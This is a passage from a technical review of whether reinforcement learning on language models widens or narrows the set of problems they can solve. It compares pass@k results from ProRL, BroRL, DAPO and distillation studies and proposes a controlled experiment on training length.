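|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (factual recall) | 256 | 253 | 315 | 266 |
| LiveCodeBench | 161 | 160 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Minerva | 76 | 75 | 75 | 89 |
| SciBench (university science) | 33 | 33 | 46 | 35 |
| OlympiadBench | 23 | 27 | 25 | 30 |
| All other benchmarks | 56 | 59 | 40 | 17 |
| Total | 605 | 607 | 501 | 437 |

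Questions that require factual recall make up about 42% of the unsolved questions at 7B and more than 60% at 14B. A model that does not know an obscure fact cannot work it out by reasoning, so these questions are a poor test of whether reinforcement learning can extend reasoning.

The Minerva questions are suspicious for a different reason. The 1.5B, 7B and 14B DeepSeek models each solved exactly 195 of the 272. If the other 77 were just hard, a model nearly ten times as large should have solved at least a few more. More likely, many of them have wrong reference answers, or the checker rejects correct answers because of their form.

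Without SimpleQA and Minerva, the 14B pairs left only 111 and 82 questions unsolved, so lack of room to improve is a good explanation for the small number of gains at 14B. It is much less convincing at 7B, where more than 270 questions remain, most of them programming problems. The 7B starting model missed 167 LiveCodeBench problems. AceReason-7B, whose training included 8,520 programming problems, solved six of these but missed eight that the starting model had solved, so coverage did not grow. The remaining problems may have been too hard for training to help.

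### Controlling what the model learned first

Ordinary language models make this hard to test, because nobody outside the company knows exactly what a model like Qwen saw in pretraining. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided the problem by building their models from scratch. (Xiang Yue, of Carnegie Mellon University, is not the Yang Yue who led the April 2025 study.)

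Their models had 100 million parameters and learned from 10 billion tokens of generated arithmetic word problems about zoos, schools and film festivals. The researchers set the difficulty of each problem by the number of arithmetic operations it required. In the main experiment, pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 operations. After pretraining, the models sometimes solved problems with 11 to 14 operations but almost never solved those with 15 to 20.

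The team next applied GRPO to about 200,000 problems from one of four difficulty ranges. To rule out lucky answers, it gave credit only if the final answer and every required intermediate step were correct. On problems from the pretraining range, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128. On harder problems, pass@128 rose by up to 42%. The most reliable gains came from training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, just beyond what the model had learned.

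The model improved little when it practiced on problems with 17 to 20 operations, which it almost never solved, or on problems within the pretraining range, which it rarely failed. GRPO learns from differences in reward between attempts at the same problem, and there were few in either case. Zhang and colleagues call the range of difficulty between these two the model's "edge of competence". They recommend training on problems that the model fails in one attempt but solves when given several, and updating the selection as the model improves.

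Their account fits much of the pattern in ProRL's results. Large graph-colouring puzzles were difficult for the starting model but within its reach, and its performance on them improved greatly with training. Abstract grids and games were often out of reach, and performance on those barely improved. The account could also reconcile NVIDIA's claims with the findings of Yue and colleagues, who tested mainly subjects that pretraining had already covered well.

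Another experiment varied the strength of the starting model directly. The team kept the reinforcement learning the same and changed the share of harder problems, those near the top of the 2-to-10-operation range, in the pretraining data. Reinforcement learning helped most when this share was 20%, raising pass@128 on problems with 15 to 20 operations by more than 22 points. The gain was smaller when pretraining included very few harder problems, because the model had too little to build on, and when it included many more, because the model had less left to learn.

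But a larger improvement did not mean a better model. More pretraining on harder problems always led to higher scores, both before and after reinforcement learning. Similarly, NVIDIA's model averaged 65.4% on the five mathematics benchmarks after thousands of steps of ProRL, still below the 69.2% that the 7B DeepSeek model scored with no further training.

Zhang and colleagues also tested how much a model must know about a subject before reinforcement learning can help. They pretrained models on problems of up to 20 operations in one setting, such as a zoo, and varied the share of two-operation problems from another, such as a school. When the second setting made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, reinforcement learning on both settings failed to teach the model to solve longer problems in the second. At 1%, the model learned to solve even those with 20 operations.

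The 1% threshold is not a general rule. In another experiment from the same paper, the second setting again made up only 0.1% of pretraining but included problems of every length, and skills transferred to it even when reinforcement learning used only the first setting. The content of the examples evidently matters as well as their number. Also, 1% of 10 billion tokens is still 100 million tokens, far more than most specialised topics would receive in a model of this size.

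The study is stronger evidence about when reinforcement learning helps than about whether it creates new abilities. Its starting models already solved nearly every problem in the pretraining range within 128 attempts, so pass@128 had almost no room to rise there, which is another ceiling effect. On the harder problems, 128 attempts are too few to show that the starting model could not succeed, so some of the apparent expansion could be rare successes that training made common. The strict grading also penalises a model for skipping a required step, so it would miss valid shortcuts like those reinforcement learning has produced in other experiments.

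The models were about 15 times smaller than ProRL's and could do only one kind of arithmetic. Solving a longer problem meant applying the same few operations more times, which is much narrower progress than finding a new approach to a mathematics problem. Each reinforcement learning run also lasted only a few hundred steps, so the experiments cannot show whether the models would have learned to solve the problems with 17 to 20 operations after thousands of steps of training on them.

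## Whether the gains depend on training length

NVIDIA explains its disagreement with Yue and colleagues by arguing that earlier runs were too short. On this view, the first few hundred steps mainly make a model better at what it can already do, and new solutions appear only after thousands of steps. Coverage might then fall early in a run and later rise above the starting model's. If every update instead further narrows the set of problems the model can solve, a longer run should leave it able to solve fewer problems than a shorter one.

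Breakthroughs can come late in training, as Sun and colleagues found with their invented programming language, but success on one family of problems is little evidence of which other problems the model can no longer solve. To choose between the predictions, researchers need to count the problems a model gains and loses the ability to solve, across a broad set, at several points in a run.

### The first few hundred steps

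Yue and colleagues tracked one training run of Qwen2.5-7B for 450 steps. Single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 gradually fell. The 26.1% probably comes from an early checkpoint, since the untrained model scored only about 10% on held-out problems from the same collection. If so, pass@256 kept falling well after the first large improvement in accuracy.

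Wu and colleagues kept a more detailed record. They trained ProRL's starting model with the DAPO method for 300 steps and tested it every 30 steps on six mathematics benchmarks, with 256 attempts per problem. The trend is clearest on OlympiadBench, which has 675 problems:

| Step | Solved | Gained since step 0 | Lost since step 0 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 594 | – | – | 88.0% |
| 30 | 585 | 13 | 22 | 86.7% |
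| 120 | 584 | 13 | 23 | 86.5% |
| 180 | 567 | 6 | 33 | 84.0% |
| 240 | 559 | 6 | 41 | 82.8% |
| 300 | 538 | 5 | 61 | 79.7% |

The decline sped up. The model lost a net 17 problems in the first 150 steps and another 39 in the next 150.

The results at step 30 also give a rough idea of how many gains and losses are due to chance. The model had probably changed little by then, so many of the 13 gains and 22 losses may be problems that it rarely solves and happened to solve in only one of the two tests. By step 300 there were far more losses but only five gains. Even an unchanged model would probably have shown more gains than that, which suggests that training had removed many of the rare successes that produce gains by chance.

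Across all six benchmarks, the number of solved problems fell from 1,345 to 1,267, with 12 gained and 90 lost. Wu and colleagues point out that coverage rose temporarily on AIME 2025, from 21 problems to 22 before ending at 20, and on Minerva, from 170 to 171 before ending at 159. A rise of one problem could easily be chance, so these results are weak evidence that coverage ever grew. The final loss of 11 problems on Minerva is more substantial.

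A 300-step run cannot refute a prediction about thousands of steps, but this one showed no sign of recovery. Short runs do not always narrow coverage. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B, a pretrained model, on 48,000 mathematics problems for 200 steps. The most common result was higher pass@1 and lower pass@1,024, especially in mathematics. But on boxnet, the robot-arm puzzle, both rose, pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1,024 from 34.0% to 51.0%.

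This result bears directly on NVIDIA's argument because ProRL's best evidence of expansion also came from boxnet. Coverage rose 17 points in only 200 steps, with no puzzles in the training data, so an improvement of this kind does not require thousands of steps. Better formatting may explain some of the gain, as it may for ProRL's lead on boxnet.

The training data also affected the direction of change. When Cheng and colleagues added 5,000 programming problems to the mathematics, coverage on CodeContests, a programming benchmark, moved in the opposite direction from when they trained on mathematics alone. Training on mathematics also moved coverage of AIME 2025 in opposite directions for Qwen and Gemma, a Google model. If runs of equal length can either expand or narrow coverage, length alone cannot explain either result.

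### How a steady shift can cause a late drop

Cheng and colleagues offer a theory of why coverage can rise or fall. In their simplified model, a language model first chooses a strategy for a problem and then carries it out. Training makes the language model more likely to choose strategies that work on the training problems. It also becomes more likely to choose them on other problems with similar features, including some where they fail.

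Suppose a test problem needs strategy B, which the model chooses 10% of the time, while training favours strategy A. Assume also that B always succeeds, A always fails, and the preference carries over in full. As training shifts the odds towards A, the chance of solving the problem changes as follows:

| Shift in odds towards A | Success rate per attempt | Chance of a success in 256 attempts | Chance of a success in 8,192 attempts |
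|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 10-fold | 1.1% | 94.1% | Over 99.9% |
| 100-fold | 0.11% | 24.7% | Over 99.9% |
| 1,000-fold | 0.011% | 2.8% | 59.8% |

Even if the odds of solving a problem on a single attempt fall at a steady rate, coverage at 256 attempts barely changes at first and then drops quickly. This could explain why the losses on OlympiadBench accelerated. It also means that a test with 8,192 attempts would show the same decline much later in training.

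The same process can make a problem solvable if training favours a rare strategy that the problem needs. In this theory, longer training can increase both gains and losses, and the balance depends on how well the training problems match the test problems. The theory relies on strong assumptions, including that internal features are fixed and that training problems have no features in common, so it describes a possible mechanism but does not predict the result of a real run.

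Cheng and colleagues found some evidence of such a shift in their own model. They sampled 16 responses to each of 240 questions before and after training, and used a language model to identify the strategy in each response. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. Yet 12.7% of the trained model's responses used a strategy that appeared in none of the starting model's 16 responses to the same question. Most of those strategies could have been present before training but too rare to appear in 16 samples.

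### From 2,000 to 3,000 steps

The two released ProRL models, v1 and v2, allow a comparison much later in training. In tests by Wu and colleagues, gains rose from 36 with v1 to 48 with v2, and losses rose from 163 to 175, so the total number of problems solved did not change. The number solved fell from 1,360 to 1,358 in mathematics and rose from 1,076 to 1,078 in other subjects.

These totals fit neither prediction well. ProRL v1 had a net loss of 127 problems, or about 64 per thousand steps. At that rate, v2 would have lost another 64, but it lost none. If longer training eventually widens coverage, v2 should have regained some problems, but it did not. On the hard mathematics problems chosen by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, v2 solved five fewer than v1, a small decline that could be due to chance.

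The 12 extra gains could be sampling noise. The published totals also compare each model only with the starting model, so they don't show how many problems v2 solved that v1 had missed.

The biggest gap in the record is the first 2,000 steps. Coverage may have fallen early and then stayed flat, or it may have dropped below v1's final total and then partly recovered. Both could produce the same v1 result, but a partial recovery would support NVIDIA's account of what long training does.

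The training recipe also changed between the two models, and v2's shorter context and length penalty both favoured brief responses. A model that learns to write shorter solutions could stop solving some problems that need long ones, and this might have cancelled out a benefit from the additional training steps.

### When NVIDIA continued the run

*BroRL* reports what happened when NVIDIA continued the ProRL recipe from v2, as a baseline for a method with 512 rollouts per prompt:

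| | Mathematics | Programming | Reasoning Gym puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL v2 | 61.69 | 52.00 | 61.29 |
| After 225 more steps | 62.08 | 52.26 | 62.10 |
| After 535 more steps | 62.02 | 52.74 | 61.45 |

*BroRL* describes this as stagnation followed by degradation. The mathematics score did stall, but its drop of 0.06 points between the last two rows is too small to count as a decline. The programming score kept improving. The puzzle score lost most of its earlier gain, but all three scores still ended slightly above those of v2.

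Whether the run had reached a limit depends on how much progress one should expect. According to *BroRL*, the original ProRL paper found that gains grew roughly with the logarithm of training time. If so, each doubling of the number of steps adds about the same amount, and 535 steps on top of 3,000 should add only about 40% as much as the thousand steps between v1 and v2. The comparison is then:

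| Gain in points | Mathematics | Programming | Reasoning Gym puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| From v1 to v2 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 2.2 |
| Expected from 535 more steps | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Observed | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

The model improved less than expected in mathematics and puzzles and more than expected in programming. Overall, this looks like a somewhat stronger slowdown than the logarithmic pattern would give, but not clear evidence of a hard ceiling. The estimate is rough because the steps in the continued run were larger than in v1. NVIDIA also widened the context from 8,000 to 16,000 tokens before continuing, so part of the early rise may have come from having more room to reason.

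The continued run used a lot of compute for such small gains. It took 133.8 hours on 64 H100 processors, or about 8,600 GPU hours, more than half of what all of ProRL v1 required. The reported scores are averages, so they don't show whether coverage rose, fell or stayed the same while the averages levelled off.

### What scaling curves measure

Researchers have tried to predict how far a run will improve by fitting a curve to its early results. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* uses an S-shaped curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, and finally flattens:

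$$R(C)=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $C$ is computation, $R_0$ is the starting score, and $A$ is the ceiling that the score approaches. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the computation needed for half of the total gain, and $B$ controls how steep the curve is. If a model starts at 30% and has a ceiling of 60%, with $C_{\text{mid}}$ at 1,000 GPU hours and $B$ at 1, it reaches 45% after 1,000 hours, 54% after 4,000 and 58.2% after 16,000. Progress slows near the ceiling even when training is working properly.

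*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated), a survey, explains that the formula separates the score a training recipe eventually reaches from how quickly it gets there. A change to the training can make a model improve sooner without raising its eventual score. According to the survey, the work behind the curve took more than 400,000 GPU hours, and model size had the greatest effect. A large model that uses only some of its parameters for each token overtook an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model using one-sixth of the reinforcement learning computation.

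That finding fits poorly with NVIDIA's claim that more training steps expand a model's abilities more than greater size alone. It doesn't refute the claim, because the fitted scores, like pass@1, don't measure coverage. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* tested the model on 1,000 held-out problems every 100 steps, with 16 responses to each, and fitted the curve to the average success rate.

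A ceiling is also hard to identify by fitting a curve before the run approaches it. Cheng and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve and a logarithmic one, which has no ceiling, to the first 200 steps of two runs, and the two curves were often almost identical over that range. They then continued both runs to step 350, nearly doubling the computation. The run on mathematics alone followed the logarithmic curve more closely, while the run that included programming levelled off on several benchmarks, as the S-shaped curve predicted.

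The two runs started from the same model, and about nine-tenths of the training problems in the mixed run were also in the mathematics run. This small difference in data apparently changed how the model responded to longer training, although each recipe was run only once. Predictions were most reliable for mathematics and least reliable for programming and planning. NVIDIA's continued run added only 18% more steps to ProRL v2, too few to show whether its scores had reached a ceiling or were still rising slowly.

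### Steps of different sizes

Comparing runs by their number of steps can be misleading, because a step can contain very different amounts of training:

| Run | Steps | Responses per step | Total responses | Responses per training problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 450 | 1,024 | 0.46 million | 230 |
| Qwen3-14B, mathematics | 200 | 8,192 | 1.6 million | 34 |
| ProRL v1 | About 2,000 | 4,096 or 8,192 | 8–16 million | 60–120 |
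| ProRL v2, continued | 535 | 8,192 | 4.4 million | 32, if the data stayed the same |

The figures for NVIDIA's runs leave out the responses that dynamic sampling discarded. In the continued run, the model wrote 10.4 million responses to obtain the 4.4 million used for training.

The 450-step run by Yue and colleagues used about as many responses as 56 steps of NVIDIA's continued run, so by that measure NVIDIA was right that earlier experiments were short. But Yue and colleagues had only 2,000 training problems, so their model went through them about 29 times and trained on each one two to four times as much as ProRL v1 did on average.

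The difference matters because Chen, Zheng and colleagues attribute narrowing to continued training on problems that a model can already solve. If they are right, the run by Yue and colleagues was short overall but included a lot of the training that narrows a model most. The drop in coverage they found could then be due to their small training set, and NVIDIA's larger and more varied data could have slowed the losses regardless of how long the training lasted.

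The comparison is harder still because ProRL v1 used twice the learning rate of Cheng and colleagues, so each of its updates could change the model more. *Scaling Up RL* also describes resets and changes to data, rewards, context length and number of rollouts, so NVIDIA's results don't isolate the effect of the additional steps.

### A test of length alone

A better experiment would keep the training problems, rewards, context length, number of rollouts and learning rate the same throughout. Researchers would schedule any reference resets in advance, for example every 500 steps, so that nobody could time them to improve a benchmark score. He et al. have already kept training stable for 4,380 steps with fixed settings, so such a run is practical.

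The researchers would save the model at the start of training and after perhaps 250, 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 steps. They would test every saved model on the same held-out problems with the same sampling settings, making thousands of attempts at each problem and recording how many succeed. The problems should include mathematics, programming and puzzles, and the checker should accept correct answers in any clear format. The researchers would repeat the training at least once with a different random seed to see whether any rise or fall recurs. They would also sample the starting model twice to measure how many gains and losses arise by chance.

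Testing at this scale takes a lot of computation, which may be why published runs rarely include it. The mathematics tests by Wu and colleagues took about 12.7 million responses per model, comparable to the 8 to 16 million used to train ProRL v1. At the fastest rate *BroRL* reports, 72.4 responses per second on 64 H100 processors, testing each saved model would take about two days. Stopping on each problem after, say, 20 successes could greatly reduce this time. The starting model solves about nine in ten of these problems, many of them easily, so most of the remaining responses would be spent on the hard ones.

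If coverage fell over the first few hundred steps and later rose above the starting model's by more than chance would explain, NVIDIA's account would be correct for that recipe. If coverage kept falling, that would support the view that narrowing accumulates. If it fell and then stayed level for a long stretch, that would match the totals for ProRL v1 and v2, and would mean that the extra steps mainly made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve.

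One more run could separate the effect of the number of steps from the effect of repetition. With the same settings but ten times as many problems, the model would see each problem a tenth as often. If coverage fell with the small pool of problems but held steady with the large one, adding training problems would remedy the narrowing, and the number of steps would matter much less.

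## More attempts per problem and outside guidance as alternatives to longer training

If every rollout on a problem fails, more training steps give the algorithm no correct response to reinforce. Developers can instead sample many more rollouts per problem or show the model a solution from an outside source. NVIDIA tried larger groups of rollouts when ProRL's scores levelled off, and other researchers have tested training with outside solutions.

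### How often a group contains a success

GRPO learns from a 0-or-1 reward only when a group of rollouts contains both successes and failures. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, give the chance of such a mixed group as

$$q_G(p)=1-(1-p)^G-p^G$$

where $G$ is the number of independent rollouts and $p$ is the success rate on the problem.

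| Success rate | Mixed group with 16 rollouts | Mixed group with 512 rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0016% | 0.05% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.16% | 5.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.6% | 40.1% |
| 1 in 100 | 14.9% | 99.4% |
| 99 in 100 | 14.9% | 99.4% |

If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, dynamic sampling keeps that problem on less than 2% of visits with 16 rollouts and on about 40% with 512. But larger groups do not reduce the number of responses needed to find a success. Thirty-two groups of 16 also contain 512 responses and have the same 40% chance of including one. Dynamic sampling wastes no correct answers to hard problems, because the groups it discards as too hard contain only failures. The larger group does have the advantage of generating all 512 responses in one step, while groups of 16 need 32 visits to the same problem, which may be more than a run makes.

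As the last row of the table shows, large groups also bring back problems that the model almost always solves, since 512 rollouts will usually include a failure. Chen, Zheng and colleagues blame narrowing on continued training on problems that a model can already solve, so larger groups could reduce coverage as well as expand it.

Partial credit can sometimes help a model make progress on a problem without fully solving it, as it did for Sun and colleagues with their invented programming language. However, *BroRL*, NVIDIA's October 2025 paper on larger groups, filters groups by the number of fully correct responses. Taken literally, that rule discards a group of failed programs even if some passed more tests than others. Practice on other problems can also help, because the model uses the same weights for all of them. If training on easier problems of the same kind raises the success rate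 from one in 1,000 to one in 100, the chance that a group of 16 responses includes both successes and failures rises from 1.6% to 14.9%.

### The theory behind BroRL

The argument for larger groups in *BroRL* starts from a simplified model that answers with a single token. Some tokens in its vocabulary are correct and the rest are incorrect. The model draws $N$ tokens and receives a reward of $R_c$ for a correct one and $R_w$ for an incorrect one, with $R_c\ge 0\ge R_w$. The theory then gives the effect of one update on $Q_{\text{pos}}$, the total probability of all correct tokens, including those the model did not draw:

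$$\Delta Q_{\text{pos}}=\frac{\eta}{N}\,(T_1+T_2+T_3)$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, and the table below gives the three terms. $Q_{\text{neg}}$ is the total probability of incorrect tokens. $A_2$ is the sum of the squared probabilities of the correct tokens the model drew, and $B_2$ is the same sum for the incorrect tokens it drew. $U_{\text{pos},2}$ and $U_{\text{neg},2}$ are the same sums for the correct and incorrect tokens it did not draw. $S_R$ is the sum of each drawn token's probability times its reward, so it is positive when the rewarded tokens outweigh the penalised ones.

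| Term | What the update does | Effect on $Q_{\text{pos}}$ |
|---|---|---|
| $T_1=(R_c-S_R)Q_{\text{neg}}A_2$ | Raises the correct tokens drawn, taking probability from incorrect ones | Never negative |
| $T_2=(S_R-R_w)Q_{\text{pos}}B_2$ | Lowers the incorrect tokens drawn, which frees probability for correct ones | Never negative |
| $T_3=S_R(U_{\text{neg},2}Q_{\text{pos}}-U_{\text{pos},2}Q_{\text{neg}})$ | Shifts the tokens that the model did not draw | Positive or negative |

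An invented example shows how the unsampled tokens can cause harm. Suppose the rewards are 1 and −1, and the model has two correct tokens, the first with a probability of 0.5 and the second with 0.1, and 40 incorrect tokens with probabilities of 0.01 each. If the model draws only the second correct token, the expression in the brackets is $0.0036+0-0.0098=-0.0062$. The update raises that token's probability but lowers the first correct token's probability by more, so the total probability of a correct answer falls. If the model draws both correct tokens and nothing else, the expression is +0.043.

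More attempts per problem make the harmful case rarer. A token with probability $p$ contributes on average $p^2(1-p)^N$ to the unsampled sums, and this contribution shrinks as the number of attempts $N$ grows. A token with a probability of 0.1 has a 19% chance of never being sampled in 16 attempts and almost no chance of this in 512. The drop is much smaller for rare tokens: at a probability of 0.001, the chance is 98% with 16 attempts and still 60% with 512.

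Since a higher success rate on a problem also raises its pass@k, the paper concludes that larger groups should improve pass@k. But the equation approximates the effect of one small update, and it doesn't directly apply to thousands of them.

Assuming a single-token answer is a more serious simplification. Real rollouts share a prompt but soon diverge, and the model then usually draws only one token in each new context, whether the group has 16 rollouts or 512. Treating each complete response as one "token" does not help, because a long response can have a probability of around $10^{-46}$ and would almost certainly go undrawn with either number of rollouts.

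The equation also covers only one problem. Training on some problems changes shared weights and can make the model worse at others, so it may solve a narrower range of problems on a benchmark. This can happen even if every update is guaranteed to improve the model's performance on the problem it is training on.

The simulation in *BroRL* has the same limits. It used a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, 10,000 of them correct, and gave each token its own adjustable score. Each run had 1,000 updates, with 4, 8, 16, 512 or 51,200 draws per update. Larger groups of draws raised the total probability of correct tokens faster, and with very large groups no correct token lost probability. That supports the theory over many steps, but every setting had the same number of updates, so the largest used 3,200 times as many draws as the setting with 16. The simulation therefore does not show that large groups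 make better use of a fixed total number of draws.

### What 512 rollouts achieved

The NVIDIA team applied the idea to ProRL v2, which had already trained for 3,000 steps. It raised the number of rollouts per problem from 16 to 512 and reduced the number of problems per step from 512 to 128. The results in *BroRL* run to 191 further steps, and NVIDIA later published scores for a longer run:

| Further steps with 512 rollouts | Hours on 64 H100s | Mathematics | Programming | Reasoning Gym puzzles |
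|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 61.69 | 52.00 | 61.29 |
| 107 | 98.1 | 62.62 | 53.31 | 62.71 |
| 134 | 122.8 | 62.85 | 53.48 | 62.82 |
| 191 | 173.8 | 63.03 | 54.20 | 63.09 |
| 419 | 393.9 | 63.66 | 56.64 | 63.40 |

All three averages kept rising. After 122.8 hours, they were 0.7 to 1.4 points higher than the continued 16-rollout run's averages after 133.8 hours. This is good evidence that ProRL v2 had not reached the highest average accuracy possible with reinforcement learning.

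However, the gains took a lot of computing time. The first 191 steps used about 11,100 GPU hours, and all 419 used about 25,200, roughly one and a half times the total for ProRL v1. NVIDIA reports that the final model used about 4% fewer tokens than the continued ProRL model on mathematics and 3% fewer on programming, but the final model had trained for almost three times as long.

About 98% of the rise in the six-benchmark mathematics average over the first 191 steps came from AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems. Accuracy on it rose from 49.58% to 57.50%, or about 2.4 more problems solved in an average attempt at the set. Scores on AMC and MATH fell slightly, and Minerva barely changed. The programming gain is more convincing because all four programming benchmarks improved.

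Among the puzzles, the model improved on algorithmic tasks (55.3 to 59.7) and logic (82.3 to 85.6), barely changed on games (25.7 to 25.8), and got slightly worse on cognition. Its score on abstract grids rose only from 5.0 to 6.3. The paper suggests that even 512 rollouts may be too few for some hard problems. If the success rate is one in a million, only about one in 2,000 groups of 512 rollouts contains a success.

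The team also compared the two recipes problem by problem after about 140 hours of training each. Over more than 10,000 problems, the 512-rollout model's average success rate was 0.33 percentage points higher. The $t$ statistic was 4.84, so random variation across the tested problems is an unlikely explanation. But the comparison used only one run of each recipe, so it doesn't measure how much two runs of the same recipe would differ. The gap is smaller than the gaps in the benchmark averages, possibly because those averages weight every benchmark equally, while this test weights every problem equally.

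Larger groups also made generation more efficient. The share of responses kept after dynamic sampling rose from 41% to 62%, and the processors generated 72.4 responses per second instead of 36.5. Over the whole run, including the time for updates, the new recipe produced about 2.2 times as many usable responses per hour. Its lead at equal time could therefore come from more training data, and the number of rollouts per problem may itself matter less.

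Both runs probably found successes on a similar number of hard problems. Suppose they drew evenly from ProRL's 136,000 training problems, and that the model solves a given problem once in 1,000 attempts. The 16-rollout run generated 10.4 million responses, about 77 per problem, which gives a 7.4% chance of at least one success. By step 107, the 512-rollout run had generated 11.2 million responses, but because it generated 512 for each problem it visited, it had reached only about 16% of the problems, and its chance was about 6.5%. On this estimate, the better scores did not come from finding solutions to more of the hard problems.

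The new recipe also used eight times as many responses per step, and the team raised the learning rate about 2.8-fold, in proportion to the square root of the batch size. A fairer control would keep 16 rollouts per problem but use 4,096 problems per step, which gives the same batch of 65,536 responses. The team acknowledges that it tried only 16 and 512 rollouts on real models, so it cannot say where the benefit levels off.

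*BroRL* and the later post from NVIDIA report single-attempt accuracy averaged over 16 responses. Pass@k appears only in the theory, so it remains untested whether 512 rollouts recovered any of the problems that ProRL had lost. The lack of pass@k results is surprising because six of the eight researchers who measured those losses in *The Invisible Leash?* also worked on *BroRL*. NVIDIA has released the final model, so others could run the same test on it.

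The only direct evidence on coverage comes from a smaller experiment by Yue and colleagues, who raised the number of rollouts from 8 to 32. The model trained with 32 had a higher pass@128 than the one trained with 8, but still solved fewer problems than the starting model. The team had the resources for only 220 steps with 32 rollouts, and pass@1 was lower because the model was still improving when training stopped. Coverage fell as training went on in the longer run with 8 rollouts, so stopping early may have preserved some coverage regardless of the number of rollouts.

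### Learning from solutions the model did not write

Supervised fine-tuning does not require the model to find a correct solution first. It trains the model on a written solution, raising the probability of each token in it, even tokens the model would almost never have chosen itself. Distillation, which produced ProRL's starting model, is one form of supervised fine-tuning.

Take a single decisive step to which the model gives a probability of $p$. With a reward of 1 for that step and 0 for anything else, the average reinforcement learning push on the step's score is proportional to

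$$p(1-p)$$

because the model must sample the step before it can receive the reward. Fine-tuning on a solution that contains the step gives a push of $1-p$. If $p$ is 0.001, the push from fine-tuning is a thousand times as large.

Yue and colleagues compared distillation and reinforcement learning in models built from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, including DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (distilled) and Oat-Zero (trained by reinforcement learning). The distilled model's pass@k curve stayed well above the starting model's, even at large $k$. They conclude that distillation can extend what the student can solve because it brings in reasoning patterns from the teacher.

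The comparison does not control for the amount or content of the training data, so it cannot show how much of the difference comes from the training method. It also does not show that reinforcement learning cannot discover such reasoning, because the teacher, DeepSeek-R1, was trained with reinforcement learning.

Wu and colleagues ran a closer comparison. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DeepMath-103K, a collection of mathematics problems, once with supervised fine-tuning and once with DAPO. These are the numbers of problems each model solved within 256 attempts:

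| Benchmark | Problems | Starting model | After fine-tuning | After DAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 19 | 19 | 20 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 15 | 19 | 17 |
| AMC 2023 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 37 |
| MATH500 | 500 | 482 | 495 | 476 |
| Minerva | 272 | 172 | 182 | 150 |
| OlympiadBench | 675 | 528 | 552 | 492 |
| Total | 1,547 | 1,256 | 1,307 | 1,192 |

Fine-tuning produced a net gain of 51 problems, and DAPO produced a net loss of 64. Without AIME 2024, fine-tuning gained 97 problems and lost 46, while DAPO gained 45 and lost 110. Both splits are more than four standard deviations from even, so chance is unlikely to explain them. Fine-tuning still shows a net gain and DAPO a net loss without Minerva, where answer formats make the scores less reliable.

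DAPO was better when the models had few attempts. On MATH500, it solved 85.0% of problems in one attempt, compared with 78.2% for the fine-tuned model, but the fine-tuned model overtook it between 8 and 16 attempts. Which method is better therefore depends partly on whether someone needs one reliable answer or can check many.

Fine-tuning gets more information than DAPO from the same problems, because it uses complete solutions rather than only final answers. If a stronger model wrote those solutions, this is another test of distillation. The fine-tuned model may also give more varied answers, which would lead to more lucky successes in 256 attempts. Even so, the result shows that training on this collection does not have to narrow coverage, and that some of DAPO's losses come from how it trains.

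### A small number of teacher solutions

Full distillation can require a large collection of solutions. Cai and colleagues tried to get a similar benefit from a few dozen by choosing problems at the edge of what the model could solve. Each round of their method has the following steps:

1. The model makes up to 256 attempts at each of 1,948 training problems, with three random seeds. The average position of its first success sets the problem's difficulty. "Frontier" problems take 33 to 256 attempts, and "Beyond" problems take more than 256.
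2. A teacher model writes solutions to between 20 and 43 Frontier and Beyond problems, and the student fine-tunes on them. The prompt asks the teacher to check its work halfway, consider another method and put the final answer in a box.
3. The student trains with GRPO on a range of difficulties that includes the hardest problems. The researchers try to keep enough problems that the student sometimes solves, so that some groups contain successes.

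The team ran three rounds on each of five models and tested them on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500, 560 problems in all. Pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. The paper also counts how many problems each model left unsolved and how many of those it later solved, from which the number of newly lost problems follows:

| Starting model | Unsolved before training | Newly solved | Newly lost |
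|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 86 | 53 | 5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50 | 15 | 4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 71 | 29 | 2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 170 | 90 | 21 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 161 | 39 | 6 |
| Total | 538 | 226 | 38 |

There were about six gains for every loss, the opposite of the pattern in ProRL. But several of the starting scores look too low. The DeepSeek model, a strong 8-billion-parameter reasoning model, solved none of the AIME 2024 problems in one attempt and only 16.7% in 256. In tests by Wu and colleagues, ProRL's much smaller starting model solved 83.3% of the same problems in 256 attempts. A short response limit or a strict answer format could explain the low scores. In that case, training that taught the model to finish its answers would look like an expansion of its reasoning.

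The paper's figures are also inconsistent. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the benchmark scores imply that 53 problems were unsolved before training, but the count above is 86. The model's single-attempt accuracy on MATH500 after training with the full method is 67.0% in one table and 60.4% in another. Ordinary reinforcement learning reached 66.4%, so the full method did either slightly better or clearly worse, depending on the table.

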